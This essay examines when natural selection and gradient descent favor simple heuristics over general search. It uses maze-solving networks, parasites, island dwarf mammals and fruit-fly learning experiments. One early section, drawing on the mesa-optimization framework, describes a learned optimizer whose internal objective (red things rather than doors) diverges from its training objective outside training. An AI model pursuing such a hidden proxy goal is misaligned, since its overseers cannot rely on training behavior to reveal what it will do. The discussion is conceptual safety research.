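# When Selection and Training Favor Simple Rules over General Reasoning

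## What do general search, heuristics and mesa-optimization mean?

Natural selection and machine learning both produce working systems that nobody designed part by part. Each process keeps the changes that score better on some measure and repeats this many times. The resulting systems differ in how flexibly they behave. A plant mostly responds to its surroundings in ways that selection settled long ago, while a person can work out what to do in a situation that no ancestor ever met. Similarly, some neural networks look up an answer, while others compute it by a method that would also work for new questions. Although flexibility seems clearly advantageous, long periods of selection or training often fail to produce it, and sometimes remove it after it has developed.

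*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the outer, selecting process the *base optimizer*. In biology this is natural selection, which to a first approximation selects for inclusive genetic fitness, meaning the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring or relatives. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain their concepts, but in a footnote they call it an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

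In machine learning the base optimizer is usually gradient descent. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. One run of the calculation from input to output is a *forward pass*, and it has a fixed number of sequential steps. Gradient descent measures the error of the output, computes for each parameter which way a small change would reduce that error, and moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. Many training runs add *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. For a single parameter $w$, one step of training is then

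$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ the size of the step and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The term $\lambda w$ pulls every parameter toward zero unless the error term pushes back. Training of this sort therefore favors circuits (parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation) that achieve much with small weights.

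### Three ways through a maze

Suppose a base optimizer has to produce an agent that crosses mazes. The agent could succeed by storing a route, such as north, north, east, or by keeping its right hand on the wall as it walks.

A third agent runs breadth-first search, as described in the lecture notes *Breadth-First Search* (Demaine, Ku and Solomon, 2020). It labels the start 0, every cell one move away 1, every unlabeled cell next to those 2, and so on until it reaches the goal. It also records which neighbor it reached each cell from, so it can trace the shortest route back from the goal to the start.

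To compare them, consider a 30-by-30 maze without loops, which has 900 cells and 899 openings between them. Suppose the route from start to goal takes 200 moves. Each move is in one of four directions, so it takes 2 bits to write down. Suppose also that the wall-following rule takes 500 bits and the search program takes 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of code. These program sizes are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

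| Agent | Description length | Running cost | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | 400 bits for each maze | One lookup per move, 200 moves | One |
| Wall follower | 500 bits in total | One look at the nearby walls per move, no map, up to about 1,800 moves | Any maze whose walls all connect to the outer wall |
| Breadth-first search | 2,000 bits in total | A map, notes on up to 900 cells, and work proportional to cells plus openings (about 1,800) before the first move; then 200 moves | Any maze that has a solution, for any start and goal |

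For a single maze, the stored route is the shortest solution. By the sixth maze, the routes take 2,400 bits, and the search program is shorter. A single route also takes more bits than the search program if it is longer than 1,000 moves. Hubinger and colleagues use a maze in this way in arguing that pressure for compact solutions favors search. In the table, though, the wall follower is more compact than the search program.

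Ranking the programs by how much computation they need gives a different order. The wall follower explores much of the maze by walking through it, while the search program does so in memory before taking a step. The search program also has to work outward one distance at a time, which takes 200 rounds in this example, each depending on the one before. That can be a serious obstacle for a neural network. *Searching for Search*, an essay written at the research company Conjecture, notes that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a hard cap on the number of serial steps it can use to make a prediction. A network with fifty steps in a forward pass could not complete 200 successive rounds in that pass, however short the program is to write down.

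The wall follower is a *heuristic*, a simple rule that usually gives good answers without working the problem out. It fails when the goal is in a chamber inside a free-standing block of walls, because an agent that starts with its hand on the outer wall will circle forever without reaching it.

Searches can also use heuristics, and large searches almost always need them. Demaine and colleagues point out that the positions of a Rubik's cube form a graph, just as the cells of a maze do, so breadth-first search applies there too. But the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and a search that takes time proportional to that number is impractical. The usual remedy is to use a rough rule to choose where to look first. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), a LessWrong forum essay, describes a general way to get such rules: drop some of the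 constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, for example, the shortest path is a straight line if one ignores the walls, so the search can first try cells with a shorter straight-line distance to the goal.

Networks that are actually trained on mazes may learn yet another method. Researchers like mazes because they can easily make the test mazes larger than the training ones; *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tests mazes up to 201 by 201. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues examined DT-Net, a network that applies the same block of layers repeatedly and so can run longer on harder problems. It was trained on 50,000 mazes, each 9 by 9 pixels and without loops. Given 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99 by 99. On mazes with loops,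 it failed by leaving the loops in its answer, which is a clue to the method it had learned.

*Dead-end filling* fails in the same way. It blocks off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the route is left. A loop has no dead end, so it stays. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net gave the same output as dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when that output was wrong. But when Knutson and colleagues let the start have more than one open neighbor, DT-Net's accuracy on the small mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved them. Still, the network had learned something far more general than a stored route, and it worked without comparing routes.

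### What counts as search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned system that meets this definition. (They gloss *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*.) The definition concerns internal structure, not behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do this.

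On a maze it knows, the stored-route agent makes exactly the same moves as the agent that runs breadth-first search. If both are products of training, only the searching agent is a mesa-optimizer, but nobody could tell which one it is without changing the maze or looking inside the agents. Looking inside is not easy either, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition to check a network against.

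The distinction matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer has its own objective, and the base optimizer selected it only for good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to search for doors or for red things. These two objectives earn the same reward in training but different rewards in mazes where the doors are blue.

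Writers differ on what counts as "search". In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try many options and evaluate each, and only its final choice counts. A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path through the world, and every action along it counts. The 2019 definition covers only selection. Demski doubts that this was obviously right, because it excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent explicit target. One process can also contain the other. A chess program has to make each move count, as a controller does, but it uses a selection process to choose the move.

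On the narrowest reading, search means going through several candidates and evaluating them. In an essay on general-purpose search, johnswentworth rejects this as a picture of how people plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that time is the tight constraint, finds a free hour, and then picks a nearby shop, rather than listing whole trips and scoring them. The essay defines general-purpose search as anything that takes in a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that achieves it. Its key property is that it can be retargeted by passing in a different goal. This definition may be too broad. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the essay, worried that it includes matrix inversion, which finds the best-fitting line through a set of points by formula, without considering any candidates.

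A recent maze solver shows how hard it is to separate search from heuristics. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a model that learns a score, called an energy, for each way of marking the cells of a maze. A hand-written loop marks every open cell, then repeatedly picks a cell at random and changes it if that lowers the energy. This is formally a search for a low score, but in practice each move erases one dead-end cell, so the procedure is again dead-end filling. A more thorough search would do worse, because the empty board had a lower energy than the correct path on every maze used in development.

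Evaluating thousands of candidates takes a lot of computation, so a base optimizer that penalizes computation would tend to select against it. It would select much less strongly against a planner that considers three candidates and relies mostly on good constraints. The useful middle sense of *general-purpose search* is a procedure that generates and evaluates candidates for many different goals or problems and returns a good one, whether it considers millions of candidates or a handful.

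### What can disappear, and why

People who say that evolution or training made something "dumber" tend to mix up brain size, the ability to learn, the ability to search, and the range of tasks a system can handle. These can easily vary separately. Knutson and colleagues trained one network with roughly ten times as many weights as another, and the smaller one did better on mazes with loops, which it had never seen. An agent that runs breadth-first search learns nothing, so it is no better after a thousand mazes than on the first. An agent that stores each route it finds by chance does learn, but it never searches. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) also treat learning and search as separate methods. A chess program may search enormous numbers of positions but play only chess, while the wall follower handles endlessly many mazes without searching.

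So evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, blind Mexican cavefish have a smaller optic tectum, a brain region that processes vision, than surface fish of the same species. This is evidence about their brain tissue and vision, but it does not show that they learn less well.

The same fish illustrate why a trait disappears in the first place. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) reviews the causes of eye and pigment loss. One cause is *direct selection against the trait*. Neural tissue uses a lot of energy, and measurements of its metabolic rate indicate that a cavefish saves a substantial amount by not maintaining eyes. It probably saves this energy on upkeep rather than construction, because the embryo still builds an eye, which then degenerates.

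Another cause is *selection for something the trait competes with*. One gene often affects several traits. If a mutation sharpens a sense that works in the dark but also shrinks the eyes, selection can favor it for the sharper sense, and the eyes are lost as a side effect. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* calls the general mechanism antagonistic pleiotropy, in which a mutation helps in one environment and harms in another.

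Finally, cave animals can lose their eyes through *relaxed selection*. In a dark cave, a mutation that damages the eyes does no harm, so such mutations can pile up. The biologist Horst Wilkens has defended this explanation of eye loss for about fifty years. Culver and colleagues think that selection and neutral mutation both contribute, and complain that most tests have covered only one of them.

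Culver and colleagues count energy saving as direct selection in their abstract and as indirect selection later on. A workable test is whether losing the trait would still benefit the animal if nothing else about the animal changed. Saving energy would, so it belongs with direct selection. It may also explain more losses than biologists used to think. According to *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, a study of how bacteria form dormant spores, growing evidence suggests that selection can favor losses that biologists often attribute to relaxed selection, especially when the trait uses a lot of energy.

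Traits can take a very long time to disappear through disuse alone. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) distinguish relaxed selection, where a trait no longer helps, from reversed selection, where it now does harm, and expect loss to be more likely under reversed selection. In one of their examples, California ground squirrels living where there are no predatory snakes kept their anti-snake behaviors, at least to some degree, for 70,000 to 300,000 years, while their resistance to venom declined. A rarely performed behavior uses very little energy, while a brain region uses energy all day, which is a reason to expect energy-intensive neural tissue to disappear faster than a rarely performed behavior.

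Gradient descent has inexact counterparts to all this. Weight decay directly penalizes any circuit with large weights. When tasks share parameters, a change that helps one may hurt another. The parallel fails for relaxed selection. If a circuit has no effect on the error, then $\partial L/\partial w$ is zero for its parameters, and without weight decay they do not change, because there is no random mutation to degrade them. With weight decay, each of them shrinks by the same small fraction at every step.

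The question is under what conditions a base optimizer selects against flexible reasoning, and general-purpose search in particular, even though a general solution was available. The answer affects whether we should expect training increasingly capable networks to produce mesa-optimizers.

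## Which animals have lost neural tissue, and where does the pattern fail?

Several groups of animals have much less neural tissue than their ancestors had. The usual examples are parasites, animals that settle in one place as adults, and large mammals that shrank on islands. The usual explanation is that these animals no longer needed a large brain or could not find enough food to support one. This explanation fits some cases well, but one famous example is half wrong, and some animals in the same circumstances kept their brains or even ended up with larger ones for their size.

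### How a family tree reveals a loss

An animal without nerve cells may have lost them, or its ancestors may never have had any. Its anatomy looks the same either way, so biologists compare DNA or protein sequences to work out which groups are most closely related. They then look for the history of gains and losses that needs the fewest changes to explain which living animals have nerve cells.

Myxozoans, microscopic parasites that live mostly in fish and worms, are so simple that biologists first classified them as protists, alongside single-celled organisms. Nesnidal, Helmkampf and colleagues (2013), in *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm*, placed them inside the Cnidaria, the group that contains corals and jellyfish, with jellyfish and their kin as their closest relatives. Myxozoans have no nerves, but corals, jellyfish and bilaterians (the group that includes worms, insects and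 vertebrates) do. The simpler explanation is that myxozoans lost their nerves, because if the common ancestor of all these animals had nerves, only two changes are required, one gain and one loss. If the ancestors of myxozoans never had nerves, then corals, jellyfish and bilaterians must each have evolved them separately, which requires three changes.

This result depends on where the myxozoans go. Some earlier analyses had put them next to the bilaterians, and on that tree the two histories tie at two changes each. (Counting changes also treats gaining a nervous system as no harder than losing one. Gaining one is surely harder, so a fairer count would favor loss on either tree.)

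Nesnidal and colleagues compared 128 proteins across 57 groups of organisms and placed myxozoans among the cnidarians, a result that 96 of 100 trees from resampled data supported. Myxozoan proteins have changed unusually fast, which can cause errors because two fast-changing lineages can look alike by chance. So they repeated the analysis without up to a third of the fastest-changing proteins, and the placement did not change. A second statistical method supported it only weakly. Still, myxozoans attach to their hosts with capsules that closely resemble the stinging capsules of jellyfish, and at least one of them has a capsule-wall gene otherwise known only from cnidarians.

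Sponges and placozoans, which are tiny flat sea animals, have no nerve cells, but it is still unclear whether their ancestors did. Comb jellies have both nerves and muscles, yet two genome studies placed them on the earliest branch of the animal tree. Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015) point out in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* that this placement would mean either that nervous systems evolved twice or that sponges and placozoans lost theirs. They suspect that fast-changing sequences distorted this result, since analyses with better safeguards tended to put sponges first. Biologists still disagree about the order of these branches, so sponges are not a usable example of a lost nervous system.

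### Parasites

Nesnidal and colleagues list nerve cells, sensory cells, the gut and the tissue layers among the things myxozoans lost. Guo, Atkinson and colleagues (2022), in *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian*, are less sure. They sequenced *Myxobolus honghuensis*, a parasite of carp, and searched for genes that other animals use on the receiving side of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. They found 5 of the 11 they looked for, and 1 of 8 genes linked to neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across a synapse. They suggest that the parasite may have a miniature nervous system, but say there is no evidence in any myxozoan of nerves like those of other cnidarians.

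The genes are weak evidence for a nervous system. Jékely and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because sponges and placozoans also have several "neuronal" genes. Placozoans even make neuropeptides, which carry signals between neurons in other animals, but they release these peptides from gland cells and have no recognizable synapses. The missing genes are also weak evidence against a nervous system. A standard search for genes that nearly all complex cells share found only 42.7% of them in the *M. honghuensis* genome, possibly because the rest have changed beyond recognition, and some of the six missing synapse genes could be present but unrecognized too. Chemical labels that bind to synaptic proteins would be a better test, and Guo and colleagues propose using them.

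Myxozoans probably became this simple in several steps. One hypothesis held that their largest group, the Myxosporea, began as a contagious tumor of some cnidarian, a change that would have removed most of their animal organization at once. The hypothesis was based partly on missing genes for programmed cell death, a process that also removes precancerous cells. Neverov, Panchin and colleagues (2023), in *Apoptotic gene loss in Cnidaria is associated with transition to parasitism*, checked those genes in more species. *Hydra*, a free-living cnidarian, has fifteen caspases, the enzymes that carry out cell death. The parasite *Polypodium* has two. *Buddenbrockia*, a myxozoan from outside the Myxosporea that still forms a millimeter-long worm with working muscles, has one, and the Myxosporea have none. The genes appear to have been lost in steps, starting before the Myxosporea existed. These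 are not neural genes, however, so the order in which nerve cells disappeared remains unknown.

Parasites can lose neural genes while gaining other genes. The genome of *M. honghuensis* is about 206 million DNA letters long, nine times the length of the smallest myxozoan genome and close to the 213 million of a free-living jellyfish that grows up to two meters across. Much of it is repetitive DNA, but Guo and colleagues also found 70 gene families that had expanded and now contain 2,068 genes, including families involved in energy use and in invading a host. The 92 families that had contracted were related to breathing, immunity and nerves.

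Blaxter and Koutsovoulos (2014), in *The evolution of parasitism in Nematoda*, object more broadly to the idea that parasites regress, and trace it to the pre-Darwinian ranking of all creatures from low to high. Parasitic roundworms have to counter their host's immune system, and some have to survive in several different hosts. The pig roundworm *Ascaris suum* hatches in the gut, bores through its wall, travels in the blood to the lungs, climbs the windpipe and is swallowed back into the gut. Related species that make such a journey grow larger and produce more offspring than those that stay put, so selection apparently maintains the journey, even though it looks like a pointless leftover from an ancestor with a more complicated life.

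### Neural tissue at one stage of life

The clearest evidence that an animal's way of life affects how much neural tissue it keeps comes from parasites that lose most of their nervous system between life stages. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that parasitizes crabs. Its larva swims freely and has a brain and sense organs, which the female uses to find a crab and settle on it. She then injects a small mass of cells, which grows into a network of roots throughout the crab's body. The adult has no limbs, gut or brain, and its nervous system is little more than a ganglion (a cluster of nerve cells) in the reproductive sac that it pushes out under the crab's abdomen.

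The adult lacks a brain because development has changed so that it no longer keeps the one the larva built. Its brain-building genes have not decayed, because selection still maintains them for the larva, which has the same genes. The change in development could reflect direct selection to save energy, or relaxed selection on whatever used to maintain the adult brain. Anatomy alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

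Orthonectids, parasites of various sea animals, develop in the reverse order. The feeding stage is a shapeless mass inside the host, without a nervous system. It produces tiny males and females that leave the host, mate and soon die without ever eating. *Dicyemida and Orthonectida* (Zverkov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2019) describes these swimmers as having several hundred body cells and no digestive, circulatory or excretory organs. Zoologists once thought they had no nerves either, but microscopy revealed both nerves and muscles, so here too the neural tissue is in the stage that has to travel.

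Dicyemids fit the pattern less well. They live in the kidneys of octopuses and their relatives and absorb food from the urine. An adult has only about 30 cells. *Dicyemid Mesozoans* (Lu, Kanda and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,012 protein-coding genes in one species, about a third as many as in *M. honghuensis*. Adult dicyemids have no recognizable nerve, muscle or sensory cells, and Zverkov and colleagues found that many of the genes for nerves and muscles are missing too. Yet the dicyemid larva has to find a new host in the open sea and apparently does so without a nervous system, which suggests that a host-seeking stage does not always need one.

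DNA evidence places two groups of parasites, the orthonectids and the dicyemids, within a large group that also contains mollusks, segmented worms and flatworms, so their simplicity must have evolved later. Biologists used to class the two together as a link between single-celled organisms and animals, and still dispute whether they became simple together or separately. Nikolaeva, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Evolutionary Events Support the Phylogenetic Placement of Orthonectida Within Annelida*, looked for features that are common in segmented worms and very rare in other animals. Orthonectids have four such features in their mitochondrial proteins, plus an unusual pair of neighboring genes. Nikolaeva and colleagues put the probability of all this arising independently at about 1.6 in 100 billion. Dicyemids have none of the four features, but trees based on whole protein sequences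 still group the two parasites together, perhaps because both have changed so fast. If orthonectids are segmented worms, they and the dicyemids are separate cases of drastic simplification, but if not, they may be a single case.

### Animals that stay in one place

Bivalves such as clams, mussels and oysters have no head, and instead of a single brain they have a few pairs of ganglia in different parts of the body. Octopuses are also mollusks, but they evolved their large brains after the two lineages had separated. The common ancestor probably had a head with some simple ganglia in it, so the bivalves probably lost only a modest amount of neural tissue. Some bivalves still have complex senses and behavior. Scallops, for example, have dozens of eyes and swim away from starfish by clapping their shells.

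The sea squirt is a more famous example, but it ends up with more neural tissue than it had as a larva. The larva, which resembles a tadpole, attaches itself by the front end and digests its tail and most of the nervous system it used to swim and choose a site. It then grows a new, larger brain between the two openings through which the adult pumps water for food. This brain helps the animal close the openings and contract its body when something disturbs it. The popular story says that a young sea squirt swims until it finds a rock, settles there for life, and eats its brain because it no longer needs one. That is roughly right about the settling but misleading about the brain, because it leaves out the replacement.

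*Oikopleura dioica*, a relative of the sea squirt, never settles on a surface. It is a small drifting animal with a tail and about 130 neurons. Tolstenkov, da Silva Mazzarini Baldinotti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral ontogeny in a pelagic tunicate reveals developmental maturation and context-dependent modulation*, report 60 to 78 neurons in the brain, 25 to 30 in a ganglion in the tail and 30 along the tail's nerve cord. With these neurons it secretes a complicated mucus structure, called a house, and inflates it around itself in about 21 seconds with a series of intricate movements. It sits inside and beats its tail to draw water through the house's filters. After three or four hours the filters clog, and it abandons the house, swims free and makes another.

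Tolstenkov and colleagues filmed 159 larvae, 106 juveniles and 60 adults and tracked their movements with software. Larvae swam at a median of 86 micrometers per second, juveniles at 342 and adults at 2,847. Adults also explored much more of the dish. Their tail strokes were strong and symmetrical outside a house, but lopsided and more tightly curved inside one. Growth accounts for some of the change with age, but differences remained after the researchers corrected for body size. The number of neurons hardly changes once the animal becomes a juvenile, but their chemistry does. The number with a marker for acetylcholine, the neurotransmitter that drives many muscles, rises from three in the larva to about twenty.

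So a small nervous system is poor evidence that an animal has few behaviors. Those behaviors may not be very flexible, though. House-building could be a fixed routine that selection has refined over a very long time, and nothing in these recordings indicates that *Oikopleura* learns or plans.

### Island dwarfs and the encephalization quotient

Large mammals often become smaller on islands, and their brains shrink along with their bodies. To find out whether a brain has shrunk more than the body would explain, biologists use the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is the actual size of the brain divided by the size expected for an animal of that body mass. In the classic version

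$$\mathrm{EQ} = \frac{E}{0.12\,P^{2/3}}$$

where $E$ is the mass of the brain and $P$ the mass of the body, both in grams. An EQ of 1 means that the brain is about as large as expected for a mammal of that size.

*Hoplitomeryx matthei* was a five-horned, deer-like animal that lived millions of years ago on an island that is now part of southern Italy. Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei*, scanned a skull and estimated a brain of 73.38 grams and a body of 28.82 kilograms. The expected brain mass is then

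$$0.12 \times 28{,}820^{2/3} \approx 0.12 \times 940 \approx 113 \text{ grams}$$

and the EQ is 73.38 divided by 113, or about 0.65. Orgebin and colleagues report 0.68, because they used an equation fitted only to even-toed hoofed mammals.

That difference is small, but other choices affect the EQ more. The space inside the skull measured 86 cubic centimeters, and the 73 grams come from a formula that allows for tissue other than brain. Some studies instead count each cubic centimeter as a gram, which would raise the EQ from 0.65 to 0.76. The body mass is also an estimate, based on the width of the joint between skull and neck. If the animal was 20% heavier than estimated, its EQ would fall to 0.58. A difference of 0.1 between two studies may therefore come from their methods alone, so comparisons within one study are safer.

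Orgebin and colleagues give *Myotragus balearicus*, a small goat-like animal from the Balearic Islands, an EQ of 0.44, well below the 0.68 of *Hoplitomeryx*. They suggest that predators and competitors explain the difference. *Hoplitomeryx* shared its island with crocodiles, a giant eagle, a giant owl and several related species, while *Myotragus* faced much less predation and competition. They admit that this kind of explanation is largely untested. It is also unclear whether *Hoplitomeryx* had a reduced brain at all, since its EQ is slightly above the 0.63 of the argali, a wild sheep of mainland Asia.

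*Myotragus* is the standard example of an island animal with a reduced brain, but the size of the reduction depends on which mainland animal it is compared with. Comparison with *Gallogoral*, a common choice, gives a drop in encephalization quotient (EQ) of 0.53. *Gallogoral* is a poor stand-in for an ancestor, and researchers used it because they had no brain measurements for closer relatives. The brain of *Myotragus* was only about 17% smaller than those of mainland bovids from the Late Miocene. If that figure refers to relative size, the drop in EQ is only about 0.09. Much of the reduction attributed to island life may have occurred before *Myotragus* reached the island.

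Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands (2025), in *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox*, set their own measurements beside earlier results for other island animals:

| Island animal | Mainland relative | Change in EQ | Change in body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Litovoi*, a small mammal from Cretaceous Romania | *Ptilodus* | −0.57 | +0.1 kg |
| *Myotragus* | *Gallogoral* | −0.53 | −91 kg |
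| *Homo floresiensis* | Early *Homo erectus* | −0.47 | −23 kg |
| Dwarf hippo, Madagascar | Common hippo | +0.07 | −1,120 kg |
| Island fox, mean of six subspecies | Gray fox | +0.09 | −1.65 kg |
| Dwarf deer, Crete | Fallow deer | +0.11 | −13.7 kg |
| *Cynotherium*, a wild dog from Sardinia | *Xenocyon* | +0.30 | −18 kg |
| Dwarf elephant, Sicily | Straight-tusked elephant | +2.6 | −7,787 kg |

The table shows more increases than decreases, but it is not a random sample of island mammals, and most of its rows depend on a few fossils. *Litovoi* was also slightly heavier than its relative, so it is not a dwarf.

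The row for the Madagascan hippo suggests a slightly large brain, which seems to contradict a well-known result. Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister of London's Natural History Museum studied extinct dwarf hippos from the same island. According to *Hippo's island life helps explain dwarf hobbit* (2009), they found brains up to 30% smaller than expected from scaling down the mainland ancestor to the same body size.

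A dwarfed mammal's brain can probably be both larger and smaller than expected, depending on the comparison. The exponent of 2/3 in the EQ formula describes how brain size varies with body size across mammal species. Within a species, brain size differs much less between large and small adults, and the exponent among the gray foxes in the 2025 study was only 0.26. If a dwarf has half its ancestor's body mass and a brain 70% as large, its EQ is higher than its ancestor's, because the EQ formula predicts a brain only 63% as large. The exponent of 0.26 predicts 84%, which makes the dwarf's brain about 16% smaller than expected.

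### The foxes that went the other way

The fox study deserves more weight than most of the fossil comparisons because it includes 287 skulls, while some of the others have only one. Island foxes live on six of California's Channel Islands, with a separate subspecies on each, and are about two-thirds the size of the mainland gray fox. Schoenberger and colleagues measured the volume of the skulls by filling them with small glass beads. Five of the six subspecies had a higher EQ than gray foxes, with the largest increase, 0.22, on Santa Cruz. Only the San Nicolas foxes had a lower EQ, by 0.09.

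San Nicolas is small, treeless, poor in food and farther from other land than the other fox islands. Schoenberger and colleagues think that brain tissue may have needed more energy than the foxes could get there. Foxes on the other islands hunt, and most can climb trees for fruit and birds. On two of those islands, including Santa Cruz, they also compete with a spotted skunk. This explanation is plausible, but it was worked out after the measurements, and with only six islands one can find an explanation for almost any pattern. For example, San Miguel is even smaller than San Nicolas, yet its foxes have a higher EQ than gray foxes. The proposed reason is that San Miguel lies close to a larger island and was once joined to it.

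People probably carried the foxes to the three southern islands, including San Nicolas, so domestication might have shrunk their brains. Domesticated carnivores have substantially smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives, perhaps because people provide their food and shelter. But two of the three southern subspecies had a higher EQ than gray foxes, which Schoenberger and colleagues take as a sign that people never really domesticated them.

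They also conclude that biologists should stop treating a reduced relative brain size as a normal part of island life. This seems right for EQ, but the foxes' brains did get smaller, possibly by more than their smaller bodies would predict. On the study's regression lines, a gray fox of 4 kilograms has a brain of about 40 cubic centimeters, and an island fox of 2.35 kilograms has about 29. Extending the gray fox's line down to that weight gives almost 35. By the standard that Weston and Lister applied to hippos, then, the island fox's brain is about 15% too small, and the best counterexample to shrinking island brains might count as an example of them. The 15% figure is rough, since it extends the line beyond the gray foxes in the sample, and the lines for the two species did not differ significantly.

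### *Homo floresiensis* and the limits of EQ

The same problems affect the most famous island dwarf, *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from the Indonesian island of Flores. A CT scan put its brain at 426 cubic centimeters, against about 1,300 in modern humans, according to the Royal Society's *Tiny brained Homo floresiensis shared common ancestor with humans* (2013). Its likeliest ancestor is an early form of *Homo erectus* from Java, whose brain averaged 860 cubic centimeters according to National Geographic (2013). *Unique Dental Morphology of Homo floresiensis and Its Evolutionary Implications* supports this ancestry with evidence from teeth. If the ancestry is correct, the brain shrank by about half.

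The anthropologist Kieran McNulty told National Geographic that the smaller body could account for the whole reduction. With an exponent of 2/3, however, halving the brain requires a body about 65% lighter. The 23-kilogram loss in the table above would be 65% only if the ancestor weighed about 35 kilograms, and most estimates for *Homo erectus* are higher. The brain therefore probably shrank more than the EQ formula predicts, unless the ancestor was not *Homo erectus*. Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010), in *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, tested several possible ancestors and found that whether the reduction was unusual for a primate depends on the ancestor and on the assumed body mass.

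Primate brains have also shrunk without island life. Montgomery and colleagues studied 37 living and 23 extinct species and found that primate brains have generally grown, both in absolute terms and relative to the body, but that they shrank along some branches in every major group. Human brains shrank by about 10% in the late Pleistocene, together with human bodies.

None of this is strong evidence of how well these animals could think. EQ rises whenever the body shrinks faster than the brain, which is presumably why the Sicilian elephant gained 2.6 points. It probably did not become several times more intelligent by losing almost eight tons. There is some evidence for EQ, since carnivores with larger brains relative to their bodies tend to be better at solving problems. But Montgomery and colleagues note that absolute brain size also matters, since it is correlated with the number of neurons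 and may be related to cognitive ability. The brain shrank in every dwarf in the table, including those whose EQ rose.

Total brain size also doesn't show which parts have changed. In *Myotragus*, the reduced parts included the olfactory bulbs, which process smell, and the back of the cortex, which in mammals mainly processes vision. As with the blind cavefish, a loss of sensory tissue does not show that the animal learned less well. Archaeologists found stone tools in the same cave as *Homo floresiensis*, which gives at least some evidence of its behavior. If it made them, it did so with a brain about a third the size of a modern human's.

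## What does cognition cost an animal?

Fossils and family trees can show that a brain shrank, but they are poor evidence of why, because moving to an island or into a host changes many parts of an animal's life at once. Experiments can separate the possible reasons. Biologists have bred animals for better learning or larger brains in unchanged surroundings and looked for what got worse. They have also tested how well individual animals learn, released them and recorded how they fared. Almost all of this work concerns brain size or simple associations, such as which fruit is bitter, so it is only indirect evidence about search or planning.

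Cognition can cost an animal in two ways. An *energy cost* is the food it takes to build, maintain and run neural tissue. A *behavioral cost* comes from what the animal does with its abilities, such as exploring a new place and encountering a predator. Energy costs apply wherever the animal lives, though they matter most when food is short. Behavioral costs depend much more on the surroundings, and the same behavior may be an advantage elsewhere.

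### Fruit flies bred for learning

Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, reviews a series of experiments that he and Frederic Mery began at the University of Fribourg. They offered fruit flies two surfaces to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one of the two contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. The flies then got fresh surfaces without quinine. A fly that remembered which fruit had been bitter would still avoid it, so the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs on the other fruit. They switched the bitter fruit from one generation to the next, so an inborn taste for orange was of no lasting use. Their learning score was

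$$S = P(\text{orange} \mid \text{pineapple was bitter}) - P(\text{orange} \mid \text{orange was bitter})$$

where each $P$ is the share of eggs that the flies laid on orange. A score of 0 means no learning, and 1 is the maximum.

At first the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected lines learned well. The unselected lines could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had made learning faster rather than created it. The selected flies also did better in a different test that required them to associate a smell with violent shaking, so selection had apparently improved a fairly general ability to learn from unpleasant experiences.

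Flies selected for fast learning did worse as larvae than unselected flies. The experimenters put eggs from each group into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain and so little food that fewer than half the larvae survived. Unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, and fast learners about 55% in theirs. Crosses between separately bred lines ruled out inbreeding, which selection tends to increase, as the cause.

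*Learning ability and longevity* (2008), by Burger, Kolss and colleagues, found that the fast learners also lived 15% shorter lives on average. They developed as quickly as other flies and resisted drying out just as well, so they were not simply weak. Burger and colleagues then tested flies from a separate experiment that had selected for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well than their controls, but the difference disappeared with age. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), Kolss and Kawecki bred flies on very poor food. These flies evolved to develop faster and survive better on it, but they learned worse as adults. Because the trade-off appears in both directions, it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of lines.

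The shorter life may hardly matter in nature. Kawecki points out that wild flies rarely live long enough to age, and considers competition among hungry larvae much more important. The trade-offs are also fairly specific, since two experiments found none between learning and resistance to parasitoids, which are wasps whose young develop inside other insects.

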